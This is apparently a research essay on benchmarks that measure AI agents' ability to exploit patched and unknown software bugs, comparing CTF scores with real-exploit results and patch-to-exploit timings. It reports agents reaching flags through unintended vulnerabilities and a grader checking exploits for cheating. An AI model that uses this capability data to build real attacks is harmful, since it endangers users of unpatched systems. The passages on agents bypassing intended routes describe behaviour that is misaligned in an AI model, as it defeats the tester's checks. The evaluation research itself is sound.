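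OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the bugs at the first level and 33.0% at the third, so R was about 2. Most agents gained far more from learning the pages than from learning the types. Learning the pages raised success by as much as 21.8 percentage points. Consistent with this, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the bugs two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away.

The same benchmark has eight simulated company networks, in which the agent must spread from machine to machine. The fullest hints for these networks included the bugs' catalogue numbers and the locations of leaked passwords, and raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%. Knowing the bugs helped less here because the agent still had to work out the order of attack and move between parts of the network.

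Hints about the type of bug helped more in *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). *BountyBench* built its tasks from 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Without any information about the bug, the eight agents together found bugs worth $9,700. When they were told the category of weakness, the total rose to $18,705. An attacker could get much of this benefit without a hint, because the standard list has fewer than 1,000 categories and an agent could try the most likely ones in turn.

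With the full bug report, the average success rate across the eight agents rose from 4% to 47%, an R of about 11.5. The reports usually contain steps for reproducing the bug, and the benchmark adds a program that shows exactly what the exploit must achieve. So the agents learned much more than the bug's location, and probably more than they would have learned from most patches.

### A ranking that changed

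BountyBench also has a real case of the ranking problem that the two invented models illustrated earlier.

| Agent | No information | Full report | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, in the Codex coding tool | 12.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the Claude Code tool | 5.0% | 57.5% | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the researchers' own agent | 5.0% | 67.5% | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1, in the researchers' own agent | 0% | 55.0% | undefined |

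The agent that found the most bugs unaided ranked only fourth of the eight agents when given the report. GPT-4.1 ranked third with the report but found no bugs without it.

The evidence is limited, since 12.5% of 40 bugs is five and 5% is two. The o3 agent also refused about 14% of the time on safety grounds, which may have reduced its number of exploits. Still, anyone who had used the full-report scores to pick the most worrying agent for finding zero-days would have picked the wrong one. For n-days with a detailed public report, those scores measure roughly the right thing.

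### Changes that introduce bugs, and tests without the patch

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Seven automatic systems looked for bugs and repaired them. Of the 63 bugs, 33 could be anywhere in a program and 30 were in code changes that the organisers pointed out. The changes with planted bugs ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, while the largest program had 4.9 million lines.

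These changes introduced bugs, whereas a patch removes one. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, says that bugs that predated the change earned no points. A fix often shows the check that the old code lacked, but a change that introduces a bug mixes faulty code with new features, and the reader has to notice what is wrong. Some changes, including one of over a million lines, had no planted bug. The task is therefore closer to reviewing new code for zero-days than to patch diffing, although the search is much smaller than in a whole program.

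The competition doesn't give a usable R either. The two kinds of task used different bugs, and differences between the teams' results came more from technical breakdowns than from skill. Several systems stopped making progress partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. However, the organisers wrote most of the bugs themselves, which avoided the common problem of models having seen the bugs in training.

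*ZeroDayBench* also uses new bugs, and tests whether models can find and patch 22 critical ones in open-source programs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not do this on their own, but developers have since released much stronger models. The task ends with a patch, so it doesn't test whether a model could have exploited the bugs it found.

*N-Day-Bench*, by mufeedvh, measures how well a model can trace a publicly known bug from a hint and explain it. The hint tells the model where the dangerous operation happens. The model then explores the code for up to 24 commands and writes a report, which a second model grades against an answer key. Despite the benchmark's name, this is quite different from attacking an n-day, because the model never sees the patch and doesn't have to write an exploit.

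When a reader suggested adding code without vulnerabilities to measure false alarms, mufeedvh agreed to count false alarms from the next run and said the rate was high. Until then, the scoring does not penalize a model that always reports a bug.

### Memorised bugs and unequal effort

Memorization can distort R in both directions. If a model has memorized an advisory, it has the description even when the researchers withhold it, which makes R too small. But a description may also lead the model to recall an exploit from its training data, which makes R too large.

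Wang and colleagues compared bugs disclosed before and after each model's training data ended and found no significant difference for any of four models. GPT-4.1's success rate at level 1, though, was 9.7% on the older bugs and 5.6% on the newer ones. It reproduced eight of the 142 newer bugs with a description and five without, so R falls from 2.7 to 1.6. These counts are too small to show whether memory was responsible for the difference.

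Effort is hard to equalise between runs with and without a hint. If both stop after the same number of steps, the agent without a hint must use some of them to find the bug, which leaves fewer for exploiting it. A higher limit would probably narrow the gap between their results. AgentCyberRange, for example, stops every web task after 150 steps, although an application has about seven bugs on average.

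When agents have no spending limit, success rates don't show differences in cost. In BountyBench, the custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent $203 to find two bugs without information, about $100 each. With the reports, it spent $63 on 27 exploits, just over $2 each. R was 13.5 by success rate, but the cost per success differed by a factor of more than 40. For an attacker who can pay for many attempts, the cost comparison is more useful, and $100 for an unknown bug is not much of an obstacle.

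### Whether the advantage is shrinking

| Study | Model and date | What the extra information was | Without it | With it | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 15 bugs | GPT-4, 2024 | Public description | 7% | 87% | 13 |
| Zhu and colleagues, CVE-Bench, 40 bugs | GPT-4o, 2025 | Public description | 13% | 25% | 1.9 (disputed) |
| Zhang and colleagues, BountyBench, 40 bugs | o3 in Codex, 2025 | Full report | 12.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 |
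| Wang and colleagues, CyberGym, 1,507 bugs | GPT-4.1, 2025 | Short description | 3.5% | 9.4% | 2.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, AgentCyberRange, 110 web bugs | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Vulnerable pages and bug types | 16.1% | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, AgentCyberRange, 8 networks | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Specific weaknesses and other hints | 31.7% | 46.3% | 1.5 |

R falls from 13 to about 2 in two years, but this may not be a real trend because the studies gave different hints and used different rules for success. A page address with a bug type helps much less than a full report, so the two values for GPT-5.5 might have been higher if the agents had received full reports like those BountyBench supplied.

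A comparison within CyberGym is fairer. Given a description, GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of bugs and GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4%, a factor of 2.3. Wang and colleagues also had both models look for unknown bugs in the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found 7, a factor of 3.1. GPT-5 therefore improved on GPT-4.1 somewhat more at finding bugs unaided than at reproducing described ones, and the advantage of having a description fell by about a quarter. I think this is weak evidence that the advantage is shrinking, because it comes from one pair of models and fairly few discoveries.

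Finding the bug was still the main obstacle in some areas in early 2026. EVMbench tests models on 120 vulnerabilities in smart contracts, the programs that control money on a blockchain. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) cites EVMbench's conclusion, based on eight models, that finding the bugs limited agents more than repairing or exploiting them did.

Strong models now find bugs that nobody pointed them to, sometimes while working on another task. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) gives agents only a bug's type and the source files to review. During these tests, agents found two unknown bugs in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and Google paid $20,000 for one of them. In *ExploitGym* (2026), agents get a known vulnerability and must use it to recover a flag. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 36 flags but used the intended vulnerability for only 15. GPT-5.5 also found an unknown bug in ComfyUI, a popular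 program for generating images, during the AgentCyberRange tests. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, which reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold.

If P(L|E) approaches 1 for all the strongest models, n-days will no longer resemble CTF tasks more closely than other attacks do. CTF scores will remain at least as good a guide to attacks on patched bugs and will become a better guide to attacks on unknown ones, because skill at exploitation will decide the outcome in both cases. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that models had not reached that point by mid-2026, at least when attacking web applications without seeing the code.

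### When nobody has promised a bug

Even an agent without hints has an advantage in nearly all these experiments, because its target is certain to contain a bug. R therefore captures uncertainty about where the bug is, but not about whether there is one.

CyberGym's results allow a rough estimate of how much more often an AI finds a bug when the code is certain to contain one. In a search of 431 projects containing 1,748 programs, GPT-4.1 found seven new bugs, or about 0.4% per program. When the code was certain to contain a particular bug, GPT-4.1 found that bug 3.5% of the time, almost nine times as often. The true factor could be larger or smaller. Google's automated testing had already removed many of the easier bugs from the 431 projects, which made the search harder, but any new bug counted as a success, which made it easier.

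With both kinds of uncertainty combined, GPT-4.1 was about 23 times as likely to succeed with a described bug as to find a new one in a given program, and GPT-5 was about 17 times as likely.

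## Benchmarks built on known bugs and how they line up with capture-the-flag scores

An attacker who has a patch still has to trigger the bug and exploit it. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often AI models succeed at these steps on large, well-defended software. K-Repro ends with a crash, while ExploitBench continues to full control of the program. If CTF scores are a good indicator of how well models attack patched bugs, the models that do best on CTF tasks should also do best on benchmarks like these.

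### Crashing the Linux kernel from a fix

Pu and colleagues built an agent called K-Repro for their kernel experiments. They ran it mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max and allowed it ten hours for each bug. The 56 successes in its first run took 12 minutes and cost $2.49 on average, while failures averaged 29 minutes and $5.96. The slowest success took 34 minutes, so an attacker could give up on any bug after an hour without losing any of these successes.

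A second run triggered 52 bugs, bringing the number triggered at least once to 63 of the 100. A third attempt at the remaining bugs raised the total to 64, and further attempts added none. The agent probably lacked the ability to trigger the other 36, rather than missing them by chance.

The researchers then took away tools and information one at a time.

| What the agent lost | Bugs triggered, out of 100 |
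|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 |
| The debugger | 55 |
| Advice on how to approach the analysis | 50 |
| Command-line tools for particular parts of the kernel | 46 |
| The developers' messages explaining the fixes | 39 |

An unchanged second run scored 52, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even the drop to 46 was not statistically significant, and a weaker model did slightly better without the command-line tools. The agent made up for the missing tools by reading more source code and calling the kernel directly.

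The messages clearly helped the agent. Without them, it failed to trigger 23 bugs it had triggered before and triggered 6 new ones, a split so uneven that chance alone would produce it only about once in 400 times. The 39% is also a rough estimate for silent fixes that an attacker has already recognised as security fixes.

The hardest bugs were those that required two operations to overlap at the right moment. The agent triggered 7 of these 24, compared with 49 of the other 76. Of those 76, it triggered 13 of the 15 in which the kernel reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, but only 36 of the 60 in which the kernel uses memory it has already released, probably because the agent had to track an object through its whole lifetime. Memorisation seems to have played little part, since the success rate was 59% for bugs fixed before the model's training data ended and 52% for later ones,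 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

K-Repro also did better than directed fuzzing, an older automatic method that generates huge numbers of inputs and favours those that get closer to the changed code. Pu and colleagues compared K-Repro with the results reported in the paper on SyzDirect, a leading directed fuzzer. They rebuilt 85 of that paper's 100 test bugs, and K-Repro triggered 57 of them, in 17 minutes on average. SyzDirect had triggered 42 of the 100, in almost 12 hours on average, with ten attempts at each bug. K-Repro would still lead by 57 to 42 if it had failed on all 15 bugs they couldn't rebuild.

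### A CTF with real bugs

K-Repro's 100 bugs came from KernelCTF, a hybrid of a CTF and a real attack. Google runs machines with real Linux kernels, and a participant who takes one over can read a flag and claim a reward. Participants may use an unknown bug or one that already has a patch. The machine is prepared and holds a flag, as in a CTF, but nobody planted the bug, and participants may not find one they can use. Google's v8CTF does the same for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of each bug.

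A benchmark built from the winning entries restores that guarantee. It also reflects where participants chose to look, with 84 of the 100 bugs in the kernel's networking code. People have published many explanations of how to attack that code, and a model may have been trained on them.

This selection did not make it easy to crash the kernel with KernelCTF's bugs. K-Repro succeeded on 67% of SyzDirect's test bugs but only 56% of KernelCTF's. An automatic fuzzer found SyzDirect's bugs, so a simple input can usually trigger them. That fuzzer could reach only three of the KernelCTF bugs. Both collections leave out bugs that nobody has managed to trigger.

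The choice of bugs matters more when the goal is an exploit. *ExploitGym* gives a model an input that already triggers a bug and asks for a working exploit, but some of its 898 bugs may not be exploitable. The benchmark's creators estimate that 60% to 70% of them allow an attacker to run code in the default setting, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A perfect model would therefore score about 65%, and the 42.4% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is about two thirds of that. An attacker who works from new patches as they come out also faces some bugs that can't be exploited, so ExploitGym resembles that attacker's situation more closely than a set of bugs already known to be exploitable would.

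### The ExploitBench ladder

Most benchmarks built on known bugs stop once the model triggers a crash or record only whether the final exploit worked. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) scores the steps between the crash and a working exploit. It gives the model the vulnerable source code of V8, the patch and a short description of the bug. The model has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action, and V8's usual protections stay on.

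The model collects up to 16 flags, which form a ladder of five rungs:

1. Reach the code that the patch changed.
2. Trigger the bug, so that the unpatched and patched versions behave differently.
3. Gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, an area meant to contain the damage from a bug.
4. Extend that control beyond the sandbox.
5. Redirect the program and run code of the attacker's choice.

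Programs check every level, and the checks on the higher levels use secret values and memory layouts that change from round to round. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with hard-coded memory addresses, and none earned credit for them.

The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each rung in at least one of three attempts. The last column counts only bugs where the model ran its own code.

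| Model | Reached | Triggered | Control inside sandbox | Control outside sandbox | Ran own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
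| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model reached the changed code in at least 38 of 41 cases (first column), which supports the assumption that a patch lets them all locate the bug.

The other columns replace some of the earlier invented probabilities with measured ones. Mythos Preview triggered 90% of the bugs it reached and ran its own code with 49% of those it triggered. GPT-5.5 triggered 66% of the bugs it reached but ran its own code with none. A benchmark that counted only crashes would have put Mythos Preview ahead by 37 to 27 and missed most of the difference between the two models. The ranking can also change between rungs. Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth at triggering bugs but second at gaining control inside the sandbox.

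In May 2026, the sandbox stopped nearly every publicly available model that reached it. Lee and Brumley doubt that more time would have helped, because the failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. The public models did best on bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser, and worst on bugs in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Mythos Preview succeeded with both types, but its attempts cost $204 each on average.

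GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, reached the top of the ladder on one bug in an attempt that cost $17.80. Even at that level, the attacker controls only the equivalent of one browser tab (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

### A perfect score and a fresh set of bugs

By September, the best model could capture every flag. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. The score is the share of available flags captured, so a model can score well without running its own code on most bugs, but a score of 100% means it ran its own code on all 41.

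Because Astra might have seen these bugs in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, still well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the results on this set as how often the model got the attacker's code to run. If the 39.0% is such a rate, Astra dropped from 100% on the old set.

Memorisation may explain part of the drop. The changing secrets in ExploitBench stop a model from copying an old exploit exactly, but not from remembering how somebody built it. There is also evidence that a model can do more than remember. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had discussed privately with the developer of an earlier exploit and dismissed as too complex. Lee says nothing about the technique was public.

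The new bugs may also be harder. Epoch AI describes the original 41 as known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run code. OpenAI says only that the new ones are high-severity, and some may have no solution. Astra also used two previously unknown bugs in its exploits in this test, so its score does not come entirely from the patched bugs. The 39% is probably a better forecast than the 100% for an attacker working from last month's patches, but 20 bugs are too few for a precise estimate.

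### CTF suites near their ceiling

The strongest models have solved all or nearly all of the tasks in some of the best-known CTF suites. Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them on Mythos Preview, which solved them all on the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 tasks in a suite of narrow challenges at least once.

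Models still have room to improve on harder suites. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses 285 difficult challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University, and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of them. In April 2026, models also had some room to improve on the UK AI Security Institute's expert tasks, described earlier.

A benchmark can hide differences between models when they all score near its maximum. Epoch AI describes how some observers concluded in spring 2026 that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview at hacking. Some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. But the models also scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, and the difference became clear only with ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

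Developers seem to be moving away from CTF suites. OpenAI's announcement of Astra lists five sets of cybersecurity scores, and the summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names four evaluations. None of these is from a conventional CTF suite. This makes it harder to check how well CTF scores predict anything for the newest models.

CTF tasks remain useful for comparing weaker models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. Through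 most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

The open models did less well on AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it can't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. Exploiting a patched bug can also take many steps. Mythos Preview needed between 110 and 200 turns when it reached the top of the ExploitBench ladder. A model that does well on short CTF tasks may therefore do worse than expected on patched bugs too.

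### The same models on both kinds of test

No published study appears to have directly tested whether CTF scores predict how models rank on known, real bugs. The best available data come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which gives four models' scores on the difficult CTF challenges and on ExploitBench. It also includes PortBench, a test unrelated to hacking in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

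| Model | CTF challenges | ExploitBench | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% | 78.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% | 60.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% | 41.7% |

The CTF and ExploitBench rankings agree except at the top, where GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview change places. Spearman's rank correlation expresses the agreement as a number between −1 (opposite orders) and 1 (the same order). With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

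ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Two of the four models differ by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

With only four models, a correlation of at least 0.8 would occur by chance one time in six, because four of the 24 possible rankings produce one that high. Seven models would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from chance at the usual 5% level. Lee and Brumley tested nine, so running one sufficiently hard CTF suite on the same nine would be a simple improvement.

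The gaps between the models' scores match less well than the models' order. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 22 percentage points on the CTF challenges but by under 3 on ExploitBench, a lead that could be chance. Mythos Preview trailed GPT-5.5 by 5 points on the CTF challenges, also within the margin of error, but led it by more than 16 on ExploitBench. Someone using only the CTF scores could have correctly predicted that GLM-5.2 would be the weakest on ExploitBench, but not that Mythos Preview would stand out.

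Known-bug benchmarks also differ in how large a gap they show between the same models. In ExploitGym's main test, which switches off several protections, Mythos Preview exploited 157 bugs and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. In Lee and Brumley's main test, with V8's protections on, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs and GPT-5.5 on none. Mythos Preview led in both, but the models look similar in the first test and very different in the second. In September, the two benchmarks also gave the same order for the three models for which OpenAI reports both scores (Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5).

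### What a general test predicts

PortBench, which tests models on rewriting ordinary programs, ranks the four models in the same order as ExploitBench, for a correlation of 1. It therefore predicted the ranking on V8 bugs slightly better than the CTF challenges, which had a correlation of 0.8. CAISI's scores on FrontierScience, a set of science olympiad problems, also have a correlation of 0.8 with ExploitBench.

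OpenAI's figures show the same pattern for newer models. Five models have scores on both ExploitGym and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and the rank correlation is about 0.82. A mathematics test doesn't directly test whether a model can attack unpatched servers. The rankings are probably similar because better models do better at nearly everything, so almost any two difficult tests will produce similar rankings.

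A correlation between CTF scores and scores on patched bugs is therefore weak evidence that the two tasks resemble each other. CTF scores would have to predict something that general tests don't, and in CAISI's data PortBench scores already put the models in the right order, which leaves nothing for CTF scores to add. A better test would use models whose hacking skill is out of line with their other abilities, for instance because a developer removed cybersecurity material from the training data.

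Indexes that combine many tests can't settle the question, because they assume the answer. CAISI's index gives each model i one number for ability, θᵢ, and each task j one number for difficulty, δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model with a higher θ then has a better chance on every task, whether it is a CTF puzzle or a V8 bug. The index cannot represent one model that is better at puzzles and another that is better at real exploits.

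Epoch AI likewise combines about fifteen benchmarks into one score and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Some of its data come from Lyptus Research's work on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. This is also a single scale, so fitting both kinds of task to it does not show that the same models do well on both.

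### Differences in tasks, tools and budgets

CTF scores can still predict how models rank on real bugs, even if models score lower on those bugs. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) cites CVE-Bench, the set of web vulnerabilities described earlier, for scores that fall by a factor of 3.5 to 6 from CTF tasks to real vulnerabilities. If every model's score fell by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same.

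GPT-5.1 Codex Max's results show how hard it is to measure such a drop. The model scored 76% on OpenAI's CTF challenges, according to Parameter's *OpenAI Warns New AI Models Could Enable Zero-Day Exploits and Complex Cyberattacks*, and triggered 56% of the bugs in K-Repro. But OpenAI normally credits a CTF task if the model solves it within 12 attempts, so the model's 64% on K-Repro with repeated attempts is the fairer comparison. However, K-Repro required only a crash, while a CTF task requires the flag. Results from one model also can't show whether models rank in the same order on both tests.

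CTF suites test some skills that matter little for exploiting a patched bug. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) finds that models without extra tools do well on cryptography and forensics but less well on exploiting compiled programs, the skill closest to attacking a kernel or a browser. A model could gain several points on a mixed suite by improving at cryptography alone. Scores also depend on how hard the tasks are, and 43 of AISI's 70 tasks are at the two easiest levels, while only 8 are at the expert level.

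How a model gets its flags also affects the comparison. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* reports that on InterCode, a set of fairly easy tasks, the typical model recovered the flag in 79% of runs but reached the exploitation stage in only 64%. On Cybench, it recovered the flag in 36% of runs but reached that stage in 70%. Flag scores therefore overstate exploitation skill on InterCode and understate it on Cybench.

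The software around the model can change the ranking by itself. Lee and Brumley repeated their tests with automatic reminders that urged the model to submit its work or keep going. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 rose from 13 bugs to 22 on the sandbox-control rung, overtaking Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. CAISI's ExploitBench scores come from runs with such reminders, but CAISI does not say whether it used them for the CTF challenges.

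Testers also limit models' effort in different ways. CAISI limited how much text a model could use on its CTF challenges and how many turns it could take on ExploitBench. ExploitGym normally has a two-hour limit, which Lee and Brumley say gave some models about eight times as many turns as others.

*POMA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems. It tested four models with the same simple tools on 55 CTF tasks, all on exploiting compiled programs, and on 10 real bugs with their patches. But the models did too badly to rank. Only one of 157 CTF runs ended with the flag, and no model fully reproduced any of the real bugs.

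The failures on the real bugs suggest that input format is a bigger obstacle there than in CTF challenges. In 4 of the 10 cases, the program rejected the model's input because the file had the wrong format, so it never reached the bug. In another 4, the program crashed for an unrelated reason. Real software often accepts only complicated files, whereas a CTF designer can keep the input simple so that the puzzle is the main difficulty.

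Lee and Brumley go further and call CTF tasks "important but orthogonal" to their benchmark, ExploitBench, because the tasks are puzzles with known solutions. That seems too strong, since ExploitBench also gives the model a program that awards flags and a bug that very likely has a solution. The main differences are the size of the software and its defences, which probably matter a great deal to a weak model and less to one like Astra.

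### No matching scores for unknown bugs

The argument is that CTF scores predict attacks on patched bugs *better* than attacks on unknown ones, so even a reliable correlation between CTF scores and scores on patched bugs would test only half of it. A full test also needs the same models' scores for finding unknown bugs. As of June 2026, the best models had saturated every public benchmark for finding bugs in source code that Epoch AI knew of.

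Some evidence suggests that the two rankings could differ. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that its advantage at discovering bugs is unclear. Companies using it found far more bugs than before, but they also spent far more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor bug and raised four false alarms.

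Irregular's FrontierCyber tests come closer to what is needed because they use real software and hardware with no planted bugs. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% of the challenges at each of the first three levels. But some challenges require a new bug while others require a known one, and two models are too few for a rank correlation.

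## Timed tests from published patch to working exploit

An exploit for a patched bug is useful only against machines that still run the old version. Let g be the time from the publication of a fix to its installation on a particular machine, and t the time an attacker needs to build the exploit. The attacker can then use the exploit on that machine for

w = g − t,

or not at all if t is longer than g. In Mandiant's 2020 analysis, attackers usually took a month or more, which is longer than the 19 days that the median Firefox fix waited for its release. K-Repro got from a kernel fix to a crash in minutes, but an attacker can do little with a crash.

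Two studies from 2026 measured the time and cost of developing an exploit from start to finish. In June, Anthropic tested its own models on Firefox and Windows patches. In October, the non-profit research group Epoch AI used an open-weight model to attack current releases of Firefox.

### What Anthropic gave its models

Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them, so attackers who can beat its update schedule can probably beat those of most other software. The 18 patches were for the JavaScript engine, the most common entry point for attacks on browsers. Mozilla shipped them in version 148 on 24 February and version 149 on 24 March. Every fix had been public for at least 90 days.

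For each patch, the model received the changed code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and one build of the engine with the fix and one without. The researchers removed the maintainers' test for the bug and withheld the advisory and the original bug report. The model had a command line and a text editor but no internet access.

The model was given a severity rating, which identified the change as a security fix. An attacker in the silent period before a release has to work that out, so the Firefox times exclude that step.

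The 21 Windows patches dated from January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended. All of them fixed kernel bugs that, like Copy Fail, let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The models received the compiled files, the list of changed functions, Microsoft's advisory, a reconstruction of the old source code and the public list of function names. They could test their programs on a live Windows machine running the vulnerable version.

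To grade a Windows attempt, the researchers' system rebuilt the submitted program and ran it from an ordinary account on a fresh machine. It then checked whether the machine crashed or the account gained full control. A language model reran the exploits and looked for cheating, such as tampering with the command that reports who is logged in. It also confirmed that each exploit used the assigned bug.

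Each model had three attempts at each patch. On Firefox, an attempt could use up to three million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The researchers timed each attempt until the model declared that it was done or used up its allowance, and kept the time of the fastest successful attempt. For the Firefox exploits, they started three new attempts from a working PoC, with the same allowance. They then added the fastest exploit time to the fastest PoC time.

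### Minutes to a crash and hours to an exploit

On Firefox, Mythos Preview produced its first PoC in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. The 14th took about three hours. These times assume that the attacker works on every patch at once, since producing 13 PoCs in sequence, at 12 minutes or more each, would take over two and a half hours. Opus 4.8, the best of Anthropic's public models in the test, produced 11 PoCs in about twice the time Mythos Preview took to produce 13.

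Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each, and the other two models produced none.

On Windows, Mythos Preview produced its first PoC in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200, or roughly $120 each. These times exclude about two hours that the researchers' tools spent preparing the files. Mythos Preview was also the only model to gain full control of the machine, which it did through eight of the bugs at a total cost of $15,700.

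| | Patches triggered | Triggered bugs exploited | Patches exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Firefox | 14/18 = 78% | 8/14 = 57% | 8/18 = 44% |
| Opus 4.8, Firefox | 11/18 = 61% | 2/11 = 18% | 2/18 = 11% |
| Mythos Preview, Windows | 18/21 = 86% | 8/18 = 44% | 8/21 = 38% |
| Opus 4.8, Windows | 15/21 = 71% | 0/15 = 0% | 0/21 = 0% |

The last column is the product of the other two. For Mythos Preview on Firefox, it is 14/18 × 8/14 = 44%. Of the four steps introduced earlier, the first column covers locating and triggering the bug, and the second covers getting from the trigger to an exploit.

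Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Their results fall a little short of that claim. The eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, and a few thousand dollars would have paid for only one or two of the eight Windows exploits. For more than half the patches in each set, Mythos Preview failed to produce an exploit. But an attacker rarely needs a month's worth of exploits, and many criminals can afford about $2,000 for full control of an unpatched Windows machine.

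### What a count of crashes misses

On PoCs alone, Mythos Preview did slightly better than Opus 4.8, by 14 to 11 on Firefox and 18 to 15 on Windows, but differences that small could easily be chance. Its lead in exploits was larger, at 8 to 2 on Firefox and 8 to 0 on Windows. If both models were equally good at exploiting Windows bugs, one of them would get all eight successes only about once in 128 times.

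Anthropic's older models show the same pattern. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, the number of Firefox bugs they could trigger rose from 2 to 11, but Opus 4.8 could exploit only 2. A rising PoC count therefore gave early warning of working exploits but little idea of when they would follow.

Even the PoC counts make the models look more alike than they are, because one success in three attempts is enough. If a model triggers a bug with probability p in a single attempt, its chance of at least one success in three is

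1 − (1 − p)³.

A model that succeeds half the time would get credit for 88% of such bugs, compared with 100% for a model that never fails. To measure reliability directly, Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts at each Firefox bug. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 bugs in all 50 attempts. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one bug.

A pass-or-fail test of exploits also hides partial progress. In several Windows attempts, Opus 4.8 built most of the parts of an exploit but could not combine them, so it scored zero, the same as a model that made no progress. The ExploitBench ladder records such progress.

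The gap between Mythos Preview and other models may be specific to software with several layers of protection. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026. Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated money, and the next-best model took about $20 million. A smart contract has no sandbox to escape, so understanding the flaw may be most of the work of exploiting it. The amounts are a rough guide to skill because they depend heavily on how much money each contract held.

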